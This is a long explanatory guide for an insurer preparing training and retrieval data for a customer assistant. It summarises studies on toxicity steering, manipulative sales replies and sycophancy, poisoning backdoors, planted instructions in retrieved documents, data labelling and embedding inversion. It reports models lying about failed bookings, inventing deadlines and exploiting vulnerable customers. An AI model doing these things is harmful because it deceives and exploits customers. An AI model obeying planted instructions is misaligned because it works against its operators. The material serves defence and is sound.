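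The order reversed when Li and colleagues applied activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it generates text. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In Olmo-1B, 384 components called attention heads each produce a separate set of activations. The researchers ran ToxiGen texts through the model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each head to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones using only that head's activations.

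If a probe can tell toxic text from harmless text, the activations for the two differ along some direction. Software can then push the activations toward the harmless side. Li and colleagues did this at 30 attention heads while the model was writing, using three different strengths, without changing the model's weights.

In the table, the first number in each pair is for the clean model and the second is for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

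| Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
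| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score of the model trained with 4chan data to 16.3, but lowered the clean model's only to 36.3. Strong steering still left the clean model at 19.8 and did far more damage to its general ability. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's.

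The 4chan model's advantage is much smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts. It scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering, so both the scores and the losses were nearly the same. The researchers had fitted their probes on ToxiGen texts, which may have helped the 4chan model more on ToxiGen.

### Why toxic text might help

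Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j

Here v_i and v_j are the directions for concepts i and j, each with length 1. A value of 0 means that concept i's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept's direction. For example, if the directions for toxicity and informal speech overlapped heavily, steering the model away from toxicity would also make its writing more formal.

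The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model that had to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions. Some sequences had to overlap, with the largest overlap at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. Sequences that were rare in the training data overlapped most with the others. As the researchers added more examples of these rare sequences, their overlap fell towards that of the common ones, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may have no clear direction for representing it.

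The evidence from the Olmo models is weaker. Adding 25% 4chan data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. It also increased the number of heads with very accurate probes. Those heads matter most because steering works best on them. These findings fit the explanation that clearer directions improved steering, but they don't show that this was the cause.

### How far the 4chan result goes

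The gain depended heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, is closest to what the insurer plans. After it, the 4chan model scored 37.6 on ToxiGen and the clean model 39.3, a gap of 1.7 points. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a gap of 11 points. Neither method used examples chosen specifically to reduce toxicity.

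Li and colleagues also used an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under this attack, with strong steering, the clean model answered 46% of 200 harmful requests and the 4chan model answered 38.5%. That difference of 15 requests could be chance. Without steering, both models answered at least 80%.

The paper describes its results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. That claim seems too strong for two training runs per mixture on one small model. The models trained on about 20 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions, and 4chan is far more extreme than the abuse on ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues themselves say that developers should find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

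Steering can also work without an unusual pretraining mixture. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a steering method that reduced toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B, an existing model with seven billion weights, using only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The model's general ability stayed close to its original level. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could try this, but one that rents a model over the internet usually can't access the activations.

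### What later studies found

The closest follow-ups measured harmful compliance or bad decisions instead of toxic language. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The last step matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They measured the attack success rate after it:

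| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the results slightly worse, and all the improvement came from the researchers' other measures. They got the rate down to about 8% by also tagging harmful passages during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to produce the tag. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, so a company that can add tags only at that stage shouldn't expect to reach 8%.

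*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with many of the same researchers. Before any later training, the model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of the models compared, at least with a standard method of generating text. But the other models had been trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing text.

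Filtering did help in the largest of these experiments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how training on text about AI affects models with 6.9 billion weights. They asked the models to choose between two actions in invented situations, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, while adding documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up roughly 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%.

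One of Tice and colleagues' results resembles Li and colleagues'. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate of bad choices to 51%, but after fine-tuning, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad behaviour may have become easier for later training to target. The pattern wasn't reliable, though, because some models that received these documents only near the end of pretraining remained worse after fine-tuning.

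The evidence for adding good examples is therefore stronger than the evidence for keeping bad ones. Filtering can also be more selective. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates which individual tokens in the training data make a model more toxic and reduces their influence during training. The method works in fine-tuning as well as pretraining, and a smaller model can do the estimating.

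### Removing facts instead of a tone

Filtering has been more successful at keeping specific facts out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Pretraining documents containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, so the filter needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

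When the researchers tested the models on each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. Their general abilities showed no clear decline. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while a few hundred steps had undone earlier protections that developers added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either.

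This protection doesn't extend to facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a reader could answer from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers could prevent these answers with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a dangerous topic. But none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

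O'Brien and colleagues tentatively explain why filtering works better on facts than on toxicity. A precise fact appears in few documents, and without them a model has nothing to learn it from. Abuse requires no precise knowledge, so a model can produce it from common words and general patterns of hostility. In their tests of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

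A filter has to be thorough even when it targets facts. *DETER* (2026), which studies how to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, notes that a model can still learn from any document the classifier misses. It also suggests that filtering may matter more in larger models, which may have room to keep the knowledge despite other attempts to suppress it.

### What applies to 20,000 chats

Li and colleagues' result gives the insurer no reason to keep its agents' abusive replies. If a chat averages 500 tokens, all 20,000 chats total 10 million tokens, while the model with 10% 4chan data was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan. The insurer's model will also have learned to recognize toxicity during pretraining, before it is trained on the chats. For the same reason, removing a few hundred chats is unlikely to cause the drop in toxicity recognition that Longpre and colleagues measured.

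Fine-tuning can still change how a model writes. GPT2-XL became less toxic when Shao and colleagues fine-tuned it on their rewritten texts. But GPT2-XL is an old model, and a current commercial one is much more polite to begin with, so the insurer has less to gain from cleaning its chats. The greater concern is that abusive replies would make a polite model ruder. Replacing a bad reply to an angry customer with a good one probably helps more than deleting it, since adding examples achieved much more than removing text in the pretraining studies. Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, which is mildly encouraging for a company that can act only at the end. But that 1% included 500 million tokens of examples.

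The *Deep Ignorance* result may carry over best of all, although it concerned biology. A model can learn about viruses from thousands of public sources, but Mrs Lindqvist's claim number presumably appears only in the insurer's own files. If editors remove every copy from the chats, the tuned model has no source from which to learn it. But if her letter is still in the document store, the search can put the number into a prompt and the model can repeat it, much as the filtered models used the abstracts.

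The insurer can measure the effect on tone if it can afford three training runs. Suppose agents were abusive in 200 of the chats. Staff could fine-tune one copy of the model on everything, one without those 200 chats and one without 200 randomly chosen harmless ones, then give all three the same messages from angry customers. The third copy shows how much of any change comes from having fewer examples. Because the abusive chats are only 1% of the total, the copies may be impossible to tell apart. If so, the insurer can leave those chats out without visibly harming the model.

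## Screening for manipulative text and planted instructions

A reply can push a customer into a bad decision without containing a rude word. Toxicity filters usually pass such replies, so the insurer has to screen for manipulation separately. It also has to guard against text someone planted to steer the assistant. Careful reading catches much manipulation, but planted text can look like any other document, so protection against it depends mostly on knowing where each document came from.

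### Manipulation in polite language

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and lets them think, while manipulation gets around their reasoning, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. An insurance agent who explains what a policy covers and costs is persuading, but one who invents a deadline is manipulating, even if the policy is a good one.

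The insurer may hold sales scripts in which agents are told to say a price "ends tonight" when it doesn't. In retention chats, where agents try to keep customers who want to leave, an agent may answer a question about cancelling by offering several discounts and never explain how to cancel. Agents may also praise a customer's poor choice because agreeing is easier. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for flattering people or agreeing with them when they need correcting.

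A sales script that politely invents a deadline contains no abuse, so lowering a toxicity classifier's threshold would flag more angry letters but still miss the script. Standard tests of finished models can miss manipulation too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a model that learned to please simulated users by lying about failed bookings and encouraging drug abuse. The model's scores on one toxicity test and two sycophancy tests often barely changed.

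Manipulative chats can easily enter a training set because the obvious way to choose good examples is to take chats that ended in a sale. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) studied a matchmaking service that sold to parents. All of the service's human agents used scarcity to create urgency, and half of the conversations labelled "golden" showed trust problems after the purchase. Software can learn the same tactics. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents optimised for profit invented deadlines and made false claims about products.

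Testing on simulated customers may hide the problem. After an agent pushed to close a sale, 18.9% of real customers resisted but only 10.7% of simulated ones did, according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026). The insurer should therefore choose chats in which the customer got a correct and complete answer, whether or not they bought anything.

### Four questions for reviewers

| Question | Evidence needed for a "yes" |
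|---|---|
| Does the agent state something that company records contradict, including a false deadline? | The agent's words and the record |
| Does the agent leave out a limit, a cheaper option or a way to cancel that the customer asked about or clearly needs? | The customer's words and the missing rule |
| Does the agent use the customer's worry, money trouble or inexperience as a reason to buy or decide now, or keep selling after a clear "no"? | The agent's words and the customer's disclosure or refusal |
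| Does the agent praise or agree with something that needed correcting? | The agent's words and the correct fact |

These questions draw on several research rubrics. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses true-or-false questions about customer service chats and requires an exact quotation for each false claim. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) separates provably false claims from pressure that involves no such claims. The rule about ignoring a refusal comes from the matchmaking study.

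Two exclusions stop reviewers from flagging ordinary good service. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, don't count sympathy or an explanation of costs as exploitation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation called for correction or doubt, so telling a customer that she made a good choice isn't sycophantic if she did.

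Suppose a customer writes, "I lost my job last month and my water heater is twelve years old. I think I need Home Plus." The agent replies:

"That's a smart choice. With money so tight, you can't afford a burst tank, so Home Plus is the safe option at £9 a month. I can only hold that price until midnight. Shall I set it up now?"

The insurer's price list guarantees the price for 30 days, and Home Plus has the usual ten-year limit on water heaters. A reviewer would fill in the form like this:

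| Problem | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Yes | "I can only hold that price until midnight." The price list gives 30 days. |
| Missing information | Yes | The customer wrote "twelve years old". The agent didn't mention the ten-year limit. |
| Pressure | Yes | "With money so tight, you can't afford a burst tank" |
| Flattery | Yes | "That's a smart choice." Home Plus wouldn't cover her tank. |

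One "yes" is enough to keep a chat out of the fine-tuning set until an editor has rewritten it. An honest version might read:

"I'm sorry to hear about your job. Home Plus wouldn't cover damage from your water heater bursting, because the heater is more than ten years old. It does cover blocked drains and lost keys, for £9 a month. That price is good for 30 days, so you don't need to decide today. You can also keep your current policy as it is."

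The new reply still mentions her job and describes the product. It will probably sell fewer upgrades to people with old water heaters, which is the right result.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers should label the same replies without seeing each other's answers. The simple percentage on which they agree can be misleading when manipulation is rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 20 of 200 replies, and 12 of those are the same. They agree on 184 replies, or 92%. But two people who each flagged a random 10% would agree on about 82%, because both would usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

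κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Staff should calculate κ separately for each question. Where κ is low, the reviewers can compare the passages they quoted, reword the question and try again on new replies.

Jiang and colleagues had two people label 300 chatbot replies. The two agreed more closely on whether a reply pushed a particular option (kappa 0.90) than on whether it exploited something the customer had disclosed (kappa 0.69).

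Language models can help with the reading, but they struggle with the same borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples and 57.3% on difficult ones. The judge should come from a different developer than the chatbot whose replies it checks. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a Gemini judge was more lenient than GPT and Claude judges about Gemini models favouring their own brand.

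Jiang and colleagues tested whether software could separate exploitative sales replies from ordinary ones. Language models not trained for the task averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Small classifiers trained for it reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message. The message matters because the same sentence can be harmless to one customer and exploitative to another. They found 4,226 replies whose label changed when they replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite. On these, a classifier given only the reply did no better than chance, while one given both the reply and the message was 96% accurate.

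The classifiers missed more exploitation when customers were in difficulty, perhaps because sympathetic messages and pressuring ones contain similar words. The insurer should have people read those chats.

### How often models manipulate and flatter

Jiang and colleagues also measured how readily chatbots manipulate customers. They gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions, some about insurance, and recorded which of two options each model recommended. They then added a line to each model's hidden instructions telling it to steer the customer to the other option. Across nine open models, the share of replies pushing that option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The Gemini models pushed it in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never did.

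Many models also exploited customers' problems. In the open models, the sales instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it wasn't an issue. The increase was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. When customers were short of money, the models often presented the cost as a saving or an investment. One bad line in the instructions can therefore undo careful work on the training data, so staff should review the instructions as well as the chats. If the insurer plans to train on logs from an older chatbot, staff should screen those too.

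These figures describe what the models wrote, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether customers followed the advice. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, studied 10,101 people. In conversations about public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Using these tactics more often didn't reliably make the model better at changing people's minds.

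Fine-tuning examples seem to be an important source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test scored whether the models' advice was too validating or indirect. Scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after instruction fine-tuning, then changed by less than three points afterward. But fine-tuning didn't increase every kind of sycophancy. All three models became less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

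Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly datasets activated a direction inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning sets, and they contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "pleased". This method might therefore flag a friendly customer service chat that contains no flattery. It also doesn't prove that the datasets caused sycophancy.

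### Does filtering the examples help?

Evidence on filtering out manipulative chats is thin. The 2025 and 2026 studies above measured manipulation or sycophancy, but none removed manipulative chats from an ordinary fine-tuning set and measured the effect on the model. The closest test is the 2024 experiment in which a model wrote replies, simulated users rated them, and the model was trained on the results. A second model removed harmful replies before each round of training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four filtering methods was clearly best.

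In one case, filtering made the manipulation harder to see. Without a filter, the model told users that a failed ticket booking had succeeded, but with a filter it talked users out of booking instead. The insurer's risk is different because its 20,000 chats are fixed, so the model can't keep producing new examples that slip past the filter. But the model can still learn from any subtle manipulation that reviewers miss.

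Some evidence supports adding good examples. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), training a small model on artificial examples with correct answers cut its sycophancy from 24% to 1% on a 100-item test. The test used the same kind of question as the training, so the improvement may not carry over to sales chats. The training set should also include cases where the customer is right and the agent changes its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained against sycophancy can become worse at changing its mind when it should.

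The way staff grade chats can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against grading rules that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness. The model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often when the rules emphasised those values. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of wrongful agreement by seven points. An insurer that adds customer profiles to its prompts should test whether they have this effect.

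### Text planted to steer a model

An attacker can plant text in training data or in documents that the assistant retrieves. Text planted in training data may create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt and then does what the attacker wants. Text planted in a retrieved document may be a false claim or an instruction to the model, such as to recommend a certain repair firm. Customers and contractors write many of the letters and chat messages in the insurer's files, so an outsider can get text into those files without breaking into its computers.

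In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that made models produce gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were too few, even though the larger models trained on much more clean text. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

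The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where the attack needed about as many planted examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000. The backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger phrase, so ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor.

A low percentage of bad documents therefore doesn't show that a collection is safe. A limit of 0.01% would allow 100 planted documents in a collection of a million and 10,000 in one of 100 million, although the attacker would need about the same number in each. Spot checks don't help much either. If 250 of the insurer's million passages were planted, a random check of 1,000 would miss them all about 78% of the time.

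The figure of 250 isn't a safety limit for other systems. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and didn't check whether these would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

An attack on retrieval may require far fewer planted texts, because a passage only has to reach the prompt when someone asks the question the attacker is targeting. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which five planted passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time.

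### Keeping track of sources

Researchers have given little attention to protecting the document store itself. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 described attacks that begin by planting text there. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences worked at that point. Much of what a company can do is ordinary record-keeping, starting with a source record for every document:

| Field | Example |
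|---|---|
| Source | Claims handbook, section 4, from the underwriting team |
| Added by and approved by | Two named employees |
| Version and date | Version 12, 3 November 2026 |
| Fingerprint | A code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone edits it |
| Where the text went | Keys of its chunks and names of any training runs |

If a document turns out to be planted, staff can use the last field to find which chunks to delete and which models to retrain. Each fine-tuning chat also needs a record, including which parts the customer wrote.

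The insurer can then decide which sources the assistant may use for which questions. Answers about cover should come only from the handbook and policy wordings. The assistant may use a customer's letter to show a claims officer what the customer said, but not as evidence of what the policy covers. If a customer wrote that "water heaters of any age are covered", this rule would stop the letter from changing the answer to someone else's question.

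New documents should stay out of the searchable index until someone has checked their source and content. An updated handbook from the underwriting team might need only a quick check, while a file from an unfamiliar contractor needs a closer one. Holding every customer letter for review would delay claims, so the software could release each letter at once to the officer handling the claim and keep it out of all other searches.

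Approved documents can change, so the company also needs a log of who changed what and when. If someone changes the age limit for water heaters from ten years to twenty, the log lets staff find the edit, restore the old version and identify customers who received the wrong answer. The indexing software can compare each file's fingerprint with the approved version's and skip any file that doesn't match.

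Finally, the company should limit what the assistant can do with retrieved text. The prompt can mark passages as reference material and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them, but the model may follow them anyway. Limits enforced by the software around the model are more reliable. An assistant that answers questions about cover doesn't need to send emails, open links or change bank details. If it helps with payments, an employee should check the original records before approving each one.

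### What content scanning misses

Scanning the text can still catch clumsy attempts, such as a letter containing commands to an AI system. Staff should scan the text that the software extracts from a file, which can include words that a person looking at the page wouldn't see. Many scanners look for text that is unusual or doesn't fit the rest of the collection, but Xu and colleagues point out that newer attacks use fluent passages that fit in well. A false sentence about water heaters can look exactly like a true one, and a backdoor's trigger may be a harmless phrase.

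Scanners also find only the problems they are designed to find. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) screened training data using a model's internal signals for eight traits, including dishonesty and sycophancy. This method can't flag a dataset with a fault that nobody anticipated. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' classifiers were less accurate on kinds of customer vulnerability that were missing from their training examples.

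Screening documents by their source records doesn't require recognising bad text, but the records can't show whether the person who approved a document was honest or careful. The insurer can require a second approver for the few documents where a false sentence would do the most harm, such as those setting out cover limits and payment details.

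## Labelling confidential documents

A sensitivity label, such as Internal or Confidential, states how people and software may handle a document. A company needs these labels because a source record shows where a document came from, but not who may read it or whether its text may go into a prompt. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes labels as metadata that should stay with a document so that the right protections apply to it. A label protects a document only if software enforces it, for example by checking permissions at every search.

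### Four levels

NIST doesn't prescribe a set of levels. A common scheme has four:

| Level | Test | Example from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The company has published it or approved it for publication | Policy wordings |
| Internal | Any employee may read it, and a leak would do little harm | Training timetable |
| Confidential | A leak would harm a customer, an employee or the business, so only people who need it for their work may read it | Claims files, salary bands |
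| Restricted | A leak could do serious or lasting harm, so only named people may read it | Medical details, fraud investigations |

Staff should start with the test for Restricted, work upwards and stop at the first test the document meets. The tests must cover both personal details and business secrets. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that people often confuse the two. An employee who thinks only of trade secrets might label a customer's diagnosis Internal.

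The level alone is often too vague. The 2023 draft by Newhouse and colleagues gives the example of "sensitive data", which covers so many kinds of information that nobody can tell from it which protections apply. A doctor's letter and a list of passwords would both be Restricted, but the letter belongs in the claims file and the passwords shouldn't be in the document store at all. The insurer can add a type, as in "Restricted: medical". Each extra type makes labelling slower and more expensive, so the insurer should add one only where the handling rules differ. It should also keep those rules in a separate list, because they change more often than the labels do. If it decides to encrypt all medical files, it can edit one rule instead of thousands of labels.

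Every document also needs an owner and a review date. The owner should come from the part of the business that uses the document, since that person knows what it is for and how much a leak would matter. Compliance staff advise on the law, and technical staff put the protections in place.

A document that mixes confidentiality levels takes the highest level of anything in it. *Data Classification Practices*, a draft NIST guide (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026), describes an email tool that applies the same rule to attachments by preventing the sender from giving an email a lower label than the attached file. The rule is safe but can restrict useful text. Most of the insurer's claims handbook explains what policies cover, which agents tell customers every day. If one chapter explained how to spot fraud, the whole handbook would become Confidential and be kept out of the customer assistant.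 The owner should move that chapter to a separate file.

### Who or what assigns the label

The author is the obvious person to label a new document, since they know it best. In the NIST email demonstration, the sender picks a level from a menu before sending. But people apply the same rules differently, and labelling a million old passages by hand is impractical.

Pattern rules look for text with a fixed form, such as a claim number or a bank card number. They run quickly, need little computing power and work on identifiers, but they can't detect that a subject is confidential. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested 48 patterns on 1,000 artificial documents. The patterns correctly sorted 84% of the documents containing passwords and other credentials, 52% of those containing personal data, and none of the medical or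 confidential ones.

The table shows how often several trained classifiers and language models failed. The false-alarm figures and the last row's figure for misses are calculated from each study's published precision, recall and other results.

| Method | Test material | Sensitive items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small trained model | US diplomatic cables | 13% | 8% |
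| Simple classifier based on word counts | The same cables | 14% | 14% |
| T5, another trained model | Enron emails | 47% | About 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, short prompt | Sentences from White House papers | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning steps and examples | The same sentences | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short prompt | The same sentences | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned for the task | Artificial documents | 1% | 2% |

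The cables come from *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026). Officials had labelled all 16,000 when they wrote them, and about half were sensitive. The simple classifier caught almost as many sensitive cables as BERT and runs on an ordinary processor, but BERT raised fewer false alarms.

The Enron result is more worrying for a company, because the material is everyday business email. In *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026) trained T5 to find personal messages among 1,702 hand-labelled emails. The model missed nearly half of the personal messages, and more than half of the emails it flagged were harmless. Some personal messages are hard to spot because they also discuss work. In one, an executive passes on the CV of someone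 he knows and wishes him luck. A larger training set might have helped.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, asked language models whether sentences revealed officials' internal deliberations, which US law allows agencies to withhold. With a short prompt, the small Qwen model missed more than half of the sentences that did. When the prompt made it reason in steps and included five examples it had previously got wrong, it missed only 20% but flagged over a quarter of the harmless sentences. With a short prompt, adding a second copy of the model to check the first and a third to settle disagreements raised the share missed to 60%. The models saw each sentence without the surrounding document, so they might do better on whole passages. The insurer could run a model of this size on its own computers, so it would not have to send unlabelled medical files to another company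 to check whether they are confidential.

Dobrovolskyi's fine-tuned model, in the last row, looks far better than the rest, but he built both the model and the test, and GPT-4 wrote about half of the training data. The model also put 32 of 100 medical documents in the wrong category. These errors mattered less for protection because it labelled all 32 as personal or confidential and none as safe. Four commercial models, all now old, flagged between 22% and 63% of the safe documents when given the same instructions.

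These results don't support letting software label documents on its own. If 100,000 of the insurer's million passages are confidential, a classifier that performed as well as BERT did on the cables would leave about 13,000 of them unprotected. The insurer can use pattern rules for identifiers and a local model for everything else, and allow software to raise a label but not lower one. A document should count as Confidential until someone has labelled it.

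#### Markings that give the answer away

A company that trains its own classifier will probably use documents it has already labelled, and many of those have the word "Confidential" printed on them. Zainab and colleagues found that the simple classifier was 99% accurate on the original cables, which contained phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET" and a letter code at the start of some paragraphs. Its accuracy was 86% on the cleaned set, which lacked these markings. The classifier had largely learned to find the markings, which is useless for old files that have none. The insurer should first delete such markings from the training and test documents.

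### How copies lose their labels

A label usually sits in a file's properties or in a header on each page. Software that prepares documents for search extracts the text and may leave the properties behind. It often deletes headers too, which DSK advises for other reasons. If both are lost, a later chunk of the file has nothing to show that the file was Restricted. The embedding has no place for a label, so the label has to go in the database record beside it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), current vector databases often hold little information of this kind.

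Other copies are easier to overlook. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise a claims file and saves the answer, the new file has no label. Pattern rules can miss translated copies, because a rule that searches for "diagnosis" won't find the Polish word. Training examples often contain only a customer's message and the agent's reply, with no record of the file they came from.

Newhouse and colleagues call making labels "stick" as data moves around one of the largest challenges for most organisations, and they say that no single technology solves it everywhere. Within its own systems, the insurer can require every copy to carry these fields:

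| Field | Example for a translated summary |
|---|---|
| Label and type | Restricted: medical |
| Source | Key and version of the claims report |
| How the copy was made | Summarised, then translated into Polish |
| Allowed readers | The source's access control list |
| Owner and review date | Head of claims, 1 June 2027 |
| Who or what chose the label | An employee's name, or the software and its version |
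| Version of the labelling rules | 3 |

When a copy draws on several sources, software can work out its label and readers automatically:

label of the copy = the highest label of any source

readers of the copy = the people who may read every source

Suppose Ana and Ben may read a claims report, while Ben and Chloe may read a salary file. Only Ben may read a summary of both, because only he may read both sources. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several AI agents, uses this rule to decide who may read a derived record, and stores the list of permitted readers when it creates the record.

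Under these rules labels can only rise, so almost every summary would eventually become Restricted unless there is a controlled way to lower them. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what AI agents may do, lets a tool's output have a lower label if the tool selects only approved fields. The insurer could approve a tool that copies only the claim number and payment date from a Restricted report. A free-text summary shouldn't qualify, since nobody can know in advance what it will contain. As *Agenra* notes, changing a label doesn't remove secrets from the text.

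Fine-tuning can't preserve the labels on individual documents, so the whole model has to take the highest label in its training set. This fits Bhatt and colleagues' rule about who may use such a model.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who steals a document's embeddings can often reconstruct much of its text, provided the attacker knows which embedding model produced them and can use that model. Some companies still treat embeddings as harmless because they look like meaningless numbers.

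Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text, a well-known method for reconstructing text from embeddings. They trained two small language models on about 8.8 million web passages and their embeddings. The first model turns a stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The software then computes the guess's embedding, and the second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to rewrite the guess. This repeats until the embeddings stop getting closer, up to a maximum of five times. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

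The method recovered these shares of the texts exactly, apart from differences in capital letters and spaces at the ends:

| Embedding model | Health-related requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

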